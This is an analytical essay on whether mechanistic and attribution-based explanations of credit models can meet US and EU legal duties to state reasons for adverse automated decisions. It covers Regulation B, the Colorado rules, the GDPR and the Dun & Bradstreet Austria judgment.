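# Can Mechanistic Explanations Satisfy Legal Duties to State Reasons for Automated Decisions?

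## The duty to give reasons and the models that now decide

A duty to give reasons obliges a decision-maker to tell a person why a decision went against them. When a statistical model makes the decision, somebody has to put its calculation into words. Consumer credit in the United States has the longest record of doing this. Since the 1970s, federal law has required lenders to state their main reasons for turning an applicant down, which they usually do in a short letter called an adverse action notice. The models behind these letters were once simple enough to work through by hand, but many newer ones are too complex for that. Researchers in a branch of AI called mechanistic interpretability have begun to trace what a neural network computes between its input and its output, so it might become possible to base the stated reasons on the model's internal computation.

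### From the application to the letter

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant with four marks against them: a short credit history, cards close to their limits, a late payment, and several recent credit inquiries (records of applications to other lenders). The lender declines the application in a letter that has room for two reasons, and it gives the late payment and the inquiries. To judge whether the letter is a good one, one has to know how the lender got from the application to those two reasons.

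The process starts with characteristics, the information about the applicant that goes into the model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which a US non-profit drafted with a working group of banks, lists the usual credit bureau characteristics: payment history, share of available credit in use, length of credit history, mix of accounts, and newly opened credit. The model combines them into a score that ranks applicants by how likely they are to default within a certain time. The lender then compares the score with a cutoff. In FinRegLab's example, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600, and looks further at those in between. Rules outside the model can also decide an application. Some lenders refuse anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, whatever the score, and must then give the bankruptcy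 as a reason.

Lenders make many of the choices that determine an applicant's stated reasons before the applicant applies. While building the model, they choose a method for measuring how much each characteristic counted and a reference profile, which is the applicant or group they will compare a rejected person with. They also assign the characteristics to reason codes, short standard phrases from a fixed list, and often merge near-duplicates. For instance, delinquencies in the last six months and current delinquencies may both become "recent delinquencies". When the lender rejects an applicant, its software ranks the characteristics by the chosen method and prints the phrases for the top few. A different reference profile or grouping could therefore produce a different letter from the same model and score.

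### The laws and their purposes

Two American laws and two European ones matter most. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a creditor that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms to give its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit score to list the key factors that lowered it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system, such as one that scores their creditworthiness, played in a significant decision about them.

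Congress added the American duty to ECOA in 1976 for several purposes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the act, outlines them in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). One purpose was to discourage discrimination, on the argument that lenders who must explain themselves will hesitate to act on grounds they could not put in a letter. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this works mainly against deliberate unequal treatment. It also works only if the letter is true, since otherwise a lender could act on an applicant's race and state an innocuous reason.

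That purpose has become more important lately. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule that ends its use of statistical evidence of unintended bias to enforce ECOA (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The rule kept the ban on deliberate discrimination and the notice requirement. With less statistical enforcement from the federal government, the individual letter arguably matters more.

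Congress also wanted applicants to learn what had counted against them, so they could improve their standing, and it wanted to expose mistakes. FinRegLab gives the example of a letter citing a default on a student loan the consumer never had. Congress expected the duty to help competition among lenders too, presumably because applicants who know why one lender refused them can look for another that weighs the same facts differently.

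The circular dealt with complex algorithms. In it, the CFPB held that a lender may not use a model if doing so leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency had turned against issuing guidance in general and did not dispute this circular's reasoning. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) noted at the time that the statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations had not changed.

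### Four kinds of model

The scorecard, the oldest kind of credit model still in wide use, gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. Developers usually set the points with logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome such as default.

Gradient-boosted trees combine many decision trees into one model. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of splits, such as whether their credit history is shorter than two years or whether they use more than 80% of their available credit, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their numbers. XGBoost, a common program for this, can generate thousands of trees for one model.

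A neural network passes the characteristics through one or more layers of intermediate quantities, each a weighted mixture of the ones before. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what an intermediate quantity will represent. A language model is a very large neural network trained on text to produce text. In lending, it could in principle read a file and decide, or it could write up another model's decision.

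Lenders have moved beyond scorecards because decision trees and neural networks can pick up patterns that depend on context. In one of FinRegLab's examples, a recent missed payment may signal much less risk on a card the applicant rarely uses than on one in constant use. A plain scorecard gives the missed payment the same points in both cases unless its designers have built in the difference. Sensitivity to context also makes reasons harder to extract, because each characteristic no longer has a fixed effect that anyone can look up.

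The extent of the change is less certain, and the best evidence covers only banks. FinRegLab found that US banks still widely used logistic regression for underwriting in 2026, but were growing more comfortable with tree-based models and neural networks. It left generative AI, which includes language models, out of its framework because few banks use it to underwrite loans. Banks doubt that they could manage the risks.

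European supervisors found a similar pattern. In *AI’s impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that the 13 banks in their workshops used tree-based models mainly for credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection, but they warn against generalising from so few banks. According to the slides published with the article, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), no bank in the sample used generative AI for credit scoring. Ten used some form of AI for it, and they made up about two-thirds of all the large supervised banks that reported having such a system in operation. This implies that only about 15 of the some 110 banks reporting to the supervisor had one. Most of the banks also kept a human in the decision, except on small retail loans.

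Newer firms may be further along. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey that included fintechs, put credit risk modelling at 54% among risk and compliance uses of AI, just behind fraud detection. But credit risk modelling covers much more than the decision to approve or decline, so the figure doesn't reliably show how many applicants such models have turned down.

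Language models could also write the letter that explains a decision to the applicant. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain a separate model's decision about a person in the German Credit data, a standard research dataset. The letter put the risk at 70%, against a limit of 25% for approval. It gave the length of the loan as the main reason, since the loan was for 48 months and approved applicants averaged around 18. The researchers scored the letter as fully faithful because it reproduced the values, directions and ranking in the figures that Claude had received. Because this checks only the writing, the letter would have passed even if the figures had misdescribed the model.

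### Two kinds of explanation

The figures behind that letter were an input attribution, which divides the model's score, or the difference between two scores, among the applicant's characteristics. A mechanistic explanation instead explains the decision by describing the parts of the model that produced it. In a neural network, these are internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have matched to a concept, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a step of the computation.

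The imaginary applicant shows how the two can differ. Shanklin and colleagues let the model add up log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, so that a higher total means more risk. The late payment adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and the high balances add nothing separately, but together they add 4. An input attribution for this applicant might read:

> Relative to an approved applicant's risk score, your late payment raised yours by 3, your recent inquiries by 2.5, and your short history and high card balances by 2 each.

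Suppose that the model is a neural network and that researchers have managed to trace the relevant part of it. A mechanistic explanation might then read:

> Your short credit history and high card balances together activated a feature for new borrowers close to their limits, and this feature raised your risk score by 4.

The lender can support the attribution just by running the model on altered applications and recording the scores. The figure of 2 is a Shapley value, a form of attribution that lenders increasingly use. It averages a characteristic's effect over every order in which the characteristics could be added. The short history adds 4 in the half of those orders where it comes after the high balances and nothing in the other half, so its average effect is 2. Supporting the mechanistic sentence requires evidence from inside the network. Researchers would have to find the feature and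 show that it responds to this combination. They would also have to replace its activity with the activity from an approved applicant's file, a technique known as patching, and check whether the 4 disappears.

Both sentences can be true of the same decision, but they suggest different letters. The lender gave the late payment and the inquiries as its two reasons because they rank highest by attribution. But correcting the card balances alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of those. If the credit bureau had misreported the balances, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check them.

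Boosted trees give good reason to doubt that knowing the mechanism would be enough for the lender. In a tree model, the same pattern would be visible as a branch that adds 4 when a short history is combined with high balances. Anyone with access to the model could read it without researching internal features. The lender would still have to decide whether the history, the balances or both count as principal reasons, and whether they come ahead of the late payment.

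Ranking characteristics by what would happen if each one alone changed does not settle this either. Shanklin and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a penalty applies if either of two things is wrong. When both are wrong, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method assigns no effect to either, although together they account for the whole penalty.

Real tree models are also large, so a lender must condense thousands of legible branches into a few phrases. Researchers are still working on how to do this. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026) examines how one measure of evidence in such models relates to adverse action reasons. A lender that could inspect a neural network's mechanism would be roughly where users of tree models already are, and would still have to write the letter giving reasons.

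### Four tests for a stated reason

The purposes of the duty suggest what to ask of any reason, whatever method produced it.

- **Is it specific?** A letter that reports only an insufficient score gives the applicant nothing to check, and Regulation B rules it out.
- **Is it accurate?** The reason has to describe what the model did with this application, a property that researchers call faithfulness. Without it the duty cannot deter discrimination.
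- **Can the applicant understand it?** "Number of credit lines" may be specific and accurate, but it leaves the reader guessing whether there were too many or too few.
- **Can the applicant use it?** Use may mean correcting an error in the file. It may also mean recourse, a change the applicant can make that would alter the decision.

A stated reason can be accurate without being useful to the person whose request was denied. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, therefore scores accuracy and usefulness separately. Its grader judges whether the stated reasons are true of the case, and then whether the request would succeed if the person changed only those facts.

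Specific wording can mislead applicants. Citing "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps them spot an error, but FinRegLab warns that some will respond by paying the mortgage first and falling behind on other debts, even though serious delinquencies on those debts would probably hurt their score just as much. A past bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, and the applicant can do nothing about it unless the record is wrong, but the lender must still disclose it if it was a principal reason for the decision.

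## What counts as a specific principal reason in United States credit law

ECOA requires only that a creditor's reasons be specific, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B adds that they must be the principal ones. Under that section, citing the creditor's internal standards or policies is too vague, and so is citing only a low score. Most of the American law on what a reason must contain is in the CFPB's official comments on the regulation. For example, *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy to name the bankruptcy in its denial letter. ECOA protects creditors that rely on the comments in good faith, which gives the comments more weight than ordinary guidance.

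### What the letter must contain

The creditor has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can state the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant of the right to request them. If it does the latter, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the creditor then has 30 days to answer. Even an informal enquiry can trigger the duty. If a lender checks a caller's record and says it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy, it has denied an application.

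Nine comments, numbered 9(b)(2)-1 to 9(b)(2)-9, deal with the reasons themselves. (The CFPB's 2022 circular on complex algorithms cites comments 2, 3 and 4 as belonging to paragraph 9(b)(1), but the official text has them under 9(b)(2).) Comment 2 requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A related comment bars a lender that had enough information to decide from giving "incomplete application" as its reason, even if some items were missing.

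Comment 4 applies this to credit scoring systems. The reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Suppose a model scores 40 characteristics, and the creditor's letter cites only the age of the applicant's oldest account. That characteristic lowered the applicant's score very little, while a recent default lowered it a lot. The letter breaks the rule because it omits the default, even though the model did score the factor it cites.

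The same comment requires a creditor to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the creditor has to say so. A creditor that uses unusual data therefore can't replace a strange but true reason with a more plausible one.

Regulation B doesn't require a specific number of reasons. Comment 1 only advises that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The letter to Shanklin and colleagues' imaginary applicant had room for two reasons, but nothing in the comments allows a lender to omit a principal reason because the letter is too short.

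Under comment 3, the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. A specific reason is therefore one that identifies which factor counted, and a lawful letter can still leave the applicant unsure what would have been better.

Regulation B does not require a lender to tell an applicant how the stated facts raised the score, so a lender need not explain, for example, that a short history and high balances together activated a feature for new borrowers close to their limits. Knowing the mechanism could still help a lender comply with comments 2 and 4, since it bears on which factors the model used and whether the letter has missed an important one. Comment 5 describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average,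 and it allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Many decisions combine a model with human judgement, and comment 7 requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender with cutoffs at 600 and 700. If an applicant scores 580, the reasons must come from the model. If an applicant scores 720 but a loan officer refuses the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same facts. A score of 650 neither passes nor fails the applicant, so a refusal after the officer's review needs reasons from both stages.

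These comments would fit awkwardly if a language model read the application file and made the decision. Regulation B classes every way of assessing creditworthiness as judgmental unless it is a scoring system derived from data and statistically validated, so a general-purpose language model would probably count as judgmental. Comment 6 ties the reasons in judgmental systems to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but here no person would have reviewed any factors.

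### Key factors behind a credit score

The same letter often includes a second list, of key factors that explain the credit score rather than the decision. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The act defines key factors by their effect on the score and requires lenders to list them in order of importance, whereas Regulation B does not require creditors to rank their principal reasons.

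The lists can differ because a credit bureau score may be only one part of the decision. For example, an applicant might have a respectable score, lowered slightly by high card balances and a short credit history. If the lender declines the loan because the applicant's income would not cover the payments, the principal reason for the refusal is insufficient income, even though the key factors behind the score are the balances and the history.

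Under Comment 9, therefore, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Disclosing that the lender obtained and used a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed delinquent debts, the letter has to give delinquent debts as the reason. The distinction also limits how far a lender can rely on its suppliers' explanations. A bureau can explain the score it sold, but the lender has to explain its own model, in which that score may be one of many characteristics.

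### Federal guidance on complex models

The comments were written for much simpler systems, and the CFPB was encouraging when it first tried to apply them to machine learning. In a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, the agency suggested that uncertainty about the law might be slowing lenders' adoption of AI. It thought AI might benefit the 26 million American adults with no credit record at the national bureaus and another 19 million whose records were too thin for a widely used scoring model.

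In the post, the CFPB described the existing rules as flexible. It pointed out that creditors need not explain how or why a factor counted, that a true reason may look unrelated to creditworthiness, and that no law prescribes a particular list of reasons. It suggested that this flexibility could help lenders whose models relied on "non-intuitive relationships" between known variables.

The agency also invited lenders to work with it on three problems. The first was how to determine the principal reasons, since the example methods in the comments dated from 1982. The second was the accuracy of explanation methods, particularly for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The third was how to word reasons so that they were true to the model and understandable, including how to describe relationships between different kinds of data. Lenders could apply to test new notices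 under policies that offered some legal protection.

The CFPB took a stricter position in a 2022 circular, holding that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. It acknowledged in an endnote that creditors need not describe how or why a factor counted, so the required contents of a letter were the same as in the post. But in the post, the CFPB had treated models whose reasons nobody could reliably extract as a problem to explore with industry, and in the circular it forbade creditors to use such models for credit decisions. The agency later added a disclaimer to the post, calling its account of the law incomplete and referring readers to the circular.

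Another endnote in the circular is especially relevant to input attribution. In it, the CFPB said that explanations a lender produces after the fact only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations. It warned that this might be impossible for some less interpretable models. It did not specify a test or an acceptable error.

Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, dealt with the sample forms in Regulation B's Appendix C, which include a checklist of common reasons. Under the official comments on that appendix, a creditor may not tick the closest item when the real factor is missing from the list, as the 2022 circular had already noted. The 2023 circular applied this rule to newer kinds of data. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender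 would likely have to give details such as the type of business or the goods bought.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, which were official statements of how the duty applies to complex models. The most important part withdrawn was probably the requirement that lenders be able to validate approximate explanations, because the comments on section 1002.9 contain nothing so explicit. One can infer that requirement from the word "accurately" in comment 2, but only to a limited extent. Under the 2022 circular, a lender broke the law by using a model whose reasons it could not establish. A critic who can rely only on the regulation may have to show that a particular letter was wrong, which is hard to do from outside the lender.

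The withdrawal did not change the regulation or its comments, so the comments on Appendix C still prohibit creditors from ticking the closest item. Applicants can still sue under ECOA, and courts can reach the circulars' conclusions without relying on them. The 2022 circular's argument about deterring discrimination drew on two appeals court decisions, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) and *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004).

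The CFPB's April 2026 rule removed the effects test, which was the basis for claims of unintended bias, from Regulation B. The rule did not change the notice duty, and in August 2026 the official text still contained all nine comments on reasons.

### Colorado's additional notice

Colorado will add its own requirements on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 AI law that the state never implemented, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). The new act covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

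After an adverse outcome, the company using the system has 30 days from the decision to give the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it;
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of their rights to correct inaccurate data and to ask for human review, which the company must offer where commercially reasonable.

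The act does not require the company to give principal reasons. Under the act, a lender could describe the system's role by writing that a model scored the application and the score was too low, which is not an adequate statement of reasons under Regulation B. The act's definition of human review is closer to the federal idea. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, and so may learn more about the decision than the applicant does.

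The reviewer is not entitled to proprietary source code or to the model's weights, which researchers normally need to trace a network's circuits. Developers must give lenders the information they reasonably need to make the disclosures, or say that they are withholding it, but a lender that buys its model may still be unable to inspect its internals.

The legislature left the details of the disclosures to the attorney general, who had to adopt rules by the act's start date. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026. The draft borrowed from federal credit law. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reported that companies would have to give specific principal reasons and that a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. The law firm Ogletree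 Deakins (2026) read the draft to mean that a company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would not comply. Such a rule would have restored the approach of the withdrawn federal circular at state level.

The office issued a revision of its August draft on 6 October and has since adopted final rules, as reported on 2 December in PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The final rules, not the August draft, determine how specific a Colorado notice has to be. They expressly cover automated decisions about existing loans and debts, and they set out when a company may refuse a request for human review.

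A lender can satisfy both federal law and the Colorado act with a single adverse action notice, but only if the notice contains everything each requires. An ordinary federal notice would fall short of the Colorado act, because federal law does not require the lender to describe the automated system's role or mention human review. The act allows the lender to add a brief statement to the federal notice that an automated system materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and exercising the Colorado rights.

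Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and applicants cannot sue under it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the office's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least a year's delay.

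California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and come closer to requiring an explanation of the mechanism. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output. But few rejected loan applicants are likely to benefit, because the rules apply only where the system decides without meaningful human involvement, and California's privacy act exempts much of the data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law.

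### What is a factor?

Comments 2 to 5 depend on the word "factor", which Regulation B never defines. This hardly matters for a scorecard that adds up points for separate characteristics, because each characteristic is a factor with its own points. But the imaginary applicant's short history and high balances added nothing separately and 4 together, so a lender with room for two reasons could send that applicant three different letters, depending on what counts as a factor.

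| Meaning of "factor" | Largest contributions to risk | Possible reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| An input | Late payment 3, inquiries 2.5, short history 2, high balances 2 | "Late payment"; "recent inquiries" |
| A combination of inputs | History with balances 4, late payment 3, inquiries 2.5 | "High card balances for a short credit history"; "late payment" |
| Something the model computes | New-borrower feature 4, late payment 3, inquiries 2.5 | "Resemblance to new borrowers close to their limits"; "late payment" |

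The examples in the comments support treating inputs as reasons. Length of residence and age of automobile are single facts about the applicant, and both example methods in comment 5 assume that each factor has its own score. But these methods date from 1982, and if their drafters had additive scorecards in mind, they did not need to decide how to treat two facts that count only in combination.

Other parts of Regulation B already treat combinations of factors as reasons. The Appendix C checklist includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which depends on both an applicant's debts and their earnings. By the same logic, "high card balances for a short credit history" should also be acceptable, and it describes what the model penalised more accurately than either factor alone.

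A lender could answer that comment 3 lets it leave out the interaction between two facts, because the interaction is part of how they counted. It could then list the history and the balances separately without mentioning their connection. That is a reasonable answer about how to word the reasons, but it does not settle how to rank them. If the pair counts as one factor, it is the largest, and a letter that gives only the late payment and the inquiries omits a principal reason in breach of comment 4. This lender could avoid the problem by listing all four facts, but if it used dozens of characteristics with many interactions between them, it would have to choose which to list.

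Computed quantities are harder to classify. Regulation B does not accept a low model score as a reason, but many ordinary characteristics are also computed. The share of available credit in use, for example, is a person's balances divided by their limits. This ratio is usually calculated before the data reach the model, so it is an input. A neural network that received the balances and limits separately might learn to calculate something similar internally. It would be strange if the same ratio could be a lawful reason in one case and not in the other.

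But most of what a network computes has no such familiar name. A lender that cited "resemblance to new borrowers close to their limits" would be relying on researchers' interpretation of a pattern of activity, and would need evidence that the label accurately describes what the model responded to. Even then, the applicant might have to guess which facts in the file produced the resemblance. In 2020 the CFPB asked a closely related question, how a notice should describe relationships between data, but neither circular answered it.

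## What European law adds on understanding and contesting a decision

A US lender can comply with Regulation B by naming the right factors, without saying how or why they affected the decision. European law requires a fuller explanation and ties it to a right to challenge the decision. The relevant rights are in the GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act, none of which requires a list of principal reasons.

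### The GDPR and credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A recital in the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

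Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the information they need to use those rights. Anyone who asks is entitled to know that such a decision took place and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences.

The word "solely" left a gap in the rule's coverage of credit decisions, because one company often calculates the score and another decides on the loan. The company that calculated the score could say it had made no decision. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. An applicant can therefore ask the agency, which knows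 how it calculated the score, for an explanation.

### The €10 phone contract

The leading case on what that explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

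The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic to CK. The agency had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. In October 2019 the court held that this explanation did not let her understand how her score had come about. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it considered that the agency had done its duty, even though the agency had disclosed nothing more.

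CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency was also to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

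The Vienna court had reason to want a check, because the information CK received included a score showing very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used, and the agency must provide it however complex the processing is. The Court reasoned that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot fully exercise their right to contest it.

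For the same reason, the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Neither would be concise and intelligible, as the GDPR requires. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have satisfied the duty by itself.

The judgment also describes a "genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism involved". The Court was writing about the decision procedure in general, not about mechanistic explanation in particular. An inventory of a network's features and circuits would probably fail for the same reason as a list of steps, while one plain sentence about what the network did with a short credit history and high balances might pass. The words "actually applied" still require the explanation to be true of the calculation that took place, so a lender that uses a neural network needs some evidence that its explanation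 is correct, though the Court did not say how much.

It did suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If Shanklin and colleagues' imaginary applicant missed the cutoff by 3.5, removing either the late payment (worth 3) or the inquiries (2.5) alone would not be enough, but bringing down the card balances (4) would reverse the decision. A counterfactual explanation could therefore name the balances, while a US letter based on the same model names the late payment and the inquiries.

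The Court gave CK less help with checking what she was told. It did not adopt the expert's list or hold that she must be able to verify the explanation herself, but she can check her personal data under the general right of access. If the Vienna court finds that the actual assessment differed from the favourable one she was shown, the agency must also explain the difference.

A company can no longer decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access when a trade secret was at stake.

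Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, which could include a network's weights or an analysis of its circuits. They could then use this technical evidence to check what the applicant was told, a use it would not have in a letter. Colorado's human reviewers, by contrast, have no right to the weights.

### Newer rights in credit and AI law

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026, a year after member states were due to write it into national law, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Article 18(8) lets a consumer request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the creditworthiness assessment, which must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the creditor to review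 the assessment and the decision.

Górski points out that the directive applies wherever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. That matters because most of the banks in the ECB's workshops kept a human involved except on small retail loans. A bank whose loan officers genuinely weigh the score might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would still owe its customers an explanation under the directive.

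The directive also limits what a lender may consider. The assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. A creditor whose model penalises applicants for the age of their car has to disclose that under Regulation B, but under the directive it might not be allowed to use the car's age at all.

The law is less clear about how much the explanation must cover the individual case. Before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, courts disagreed about what the GDPR required. An Amsterdam appeals court required only the general weights a system gives each factor, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. But in the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice argued that people should also get the reasons for their own result.

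A model's general weights can mislead people about how it reached a particular decision. In Górski's example, income has half the weight overall, but credit history decides one application. Giving only general weights is hard to defend after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which entitles people to an explanation of the result in their own case. Górski expects courts to read the directive in light of the GDPR because their wording is so similar.

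Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the directive instead. Article 86 might still help someone borrowing for a small business, who is not a consumer, if a human made the final decision and the GDPR right did not apply either.

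The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, has made it unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. In July, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is among the remedies, in a different chapter from those duties, so one can argue that it started on time. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so one can also argue that it should wait for the rules on those systems.

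The omnibus has not yet changed the GDPR. The European Commission proposed amending Article 22, but the digital rights network EDRi reported in March that the member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, and welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position in October. They cannot negotiate a final text until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

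### What it takes to contest a decision

An explanation can meet these standards and still give an applicant little basis for contesting the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting a past one. Telling an applicant that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan helps with recourse, but it is a poor way to reveal that the lender had the wrong data or that the model made a mistake. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

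Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a more general limit for three common explanation methods, including counterfactuals. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that someone almost identical would have been approved. If the two should be treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. The explanation shows that the model gets either the applicant's case or a very similar one wrong, which is true of most models, but doesn't show that the applicant's rejection was wrong.

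They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The applicant could show that the lender's data were wrong and that the correct data would have led to approval. The applicant could also present relevant facts that the model did not use, or show that equally good models give different results for the same applicant.

The last of these can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a lender's development process could equally well have produced any of ten models, of which seven would refuse the applicant and three would approve. Three models are wrong if refusal is correct, and seven are wrong if approval is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason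 to prefer the model it chose.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence, including limited access to query the model. They acknowledge that lenders would have to train several compliant models, might reveal proprietary information, and would have to process whatever applicants submitted. Their reading goes well beyond what the Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

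They did not analyse mechanistic interpretability, but they expect their conclusion to hold for it too. This seems likely, because tracing a network can show that it penalised high balances combined with a short credit history, but not whether this applicant would have repaid. The applicant could still learn from the tracing which entries in the file to check for errors.

### Explanation or justification?

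Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. An attribution method might show that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, and a counterfactual might show that the applicant would have been approved at 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger and still wouldn't know why age should count against them. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders comply formally and consumers gain nothing.

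The argument rests on a distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to the result, not to describe the neurons that fired while deciding the case. Górski likewise wants lenders to set out the relevant facts, legal rules and contract terms, with a chain of reasoning that the consumer can dispute. Górski also holds that a bank relying on a credit agency's score should still give its own reasons, as a Polish court must when it follows an expert witness.

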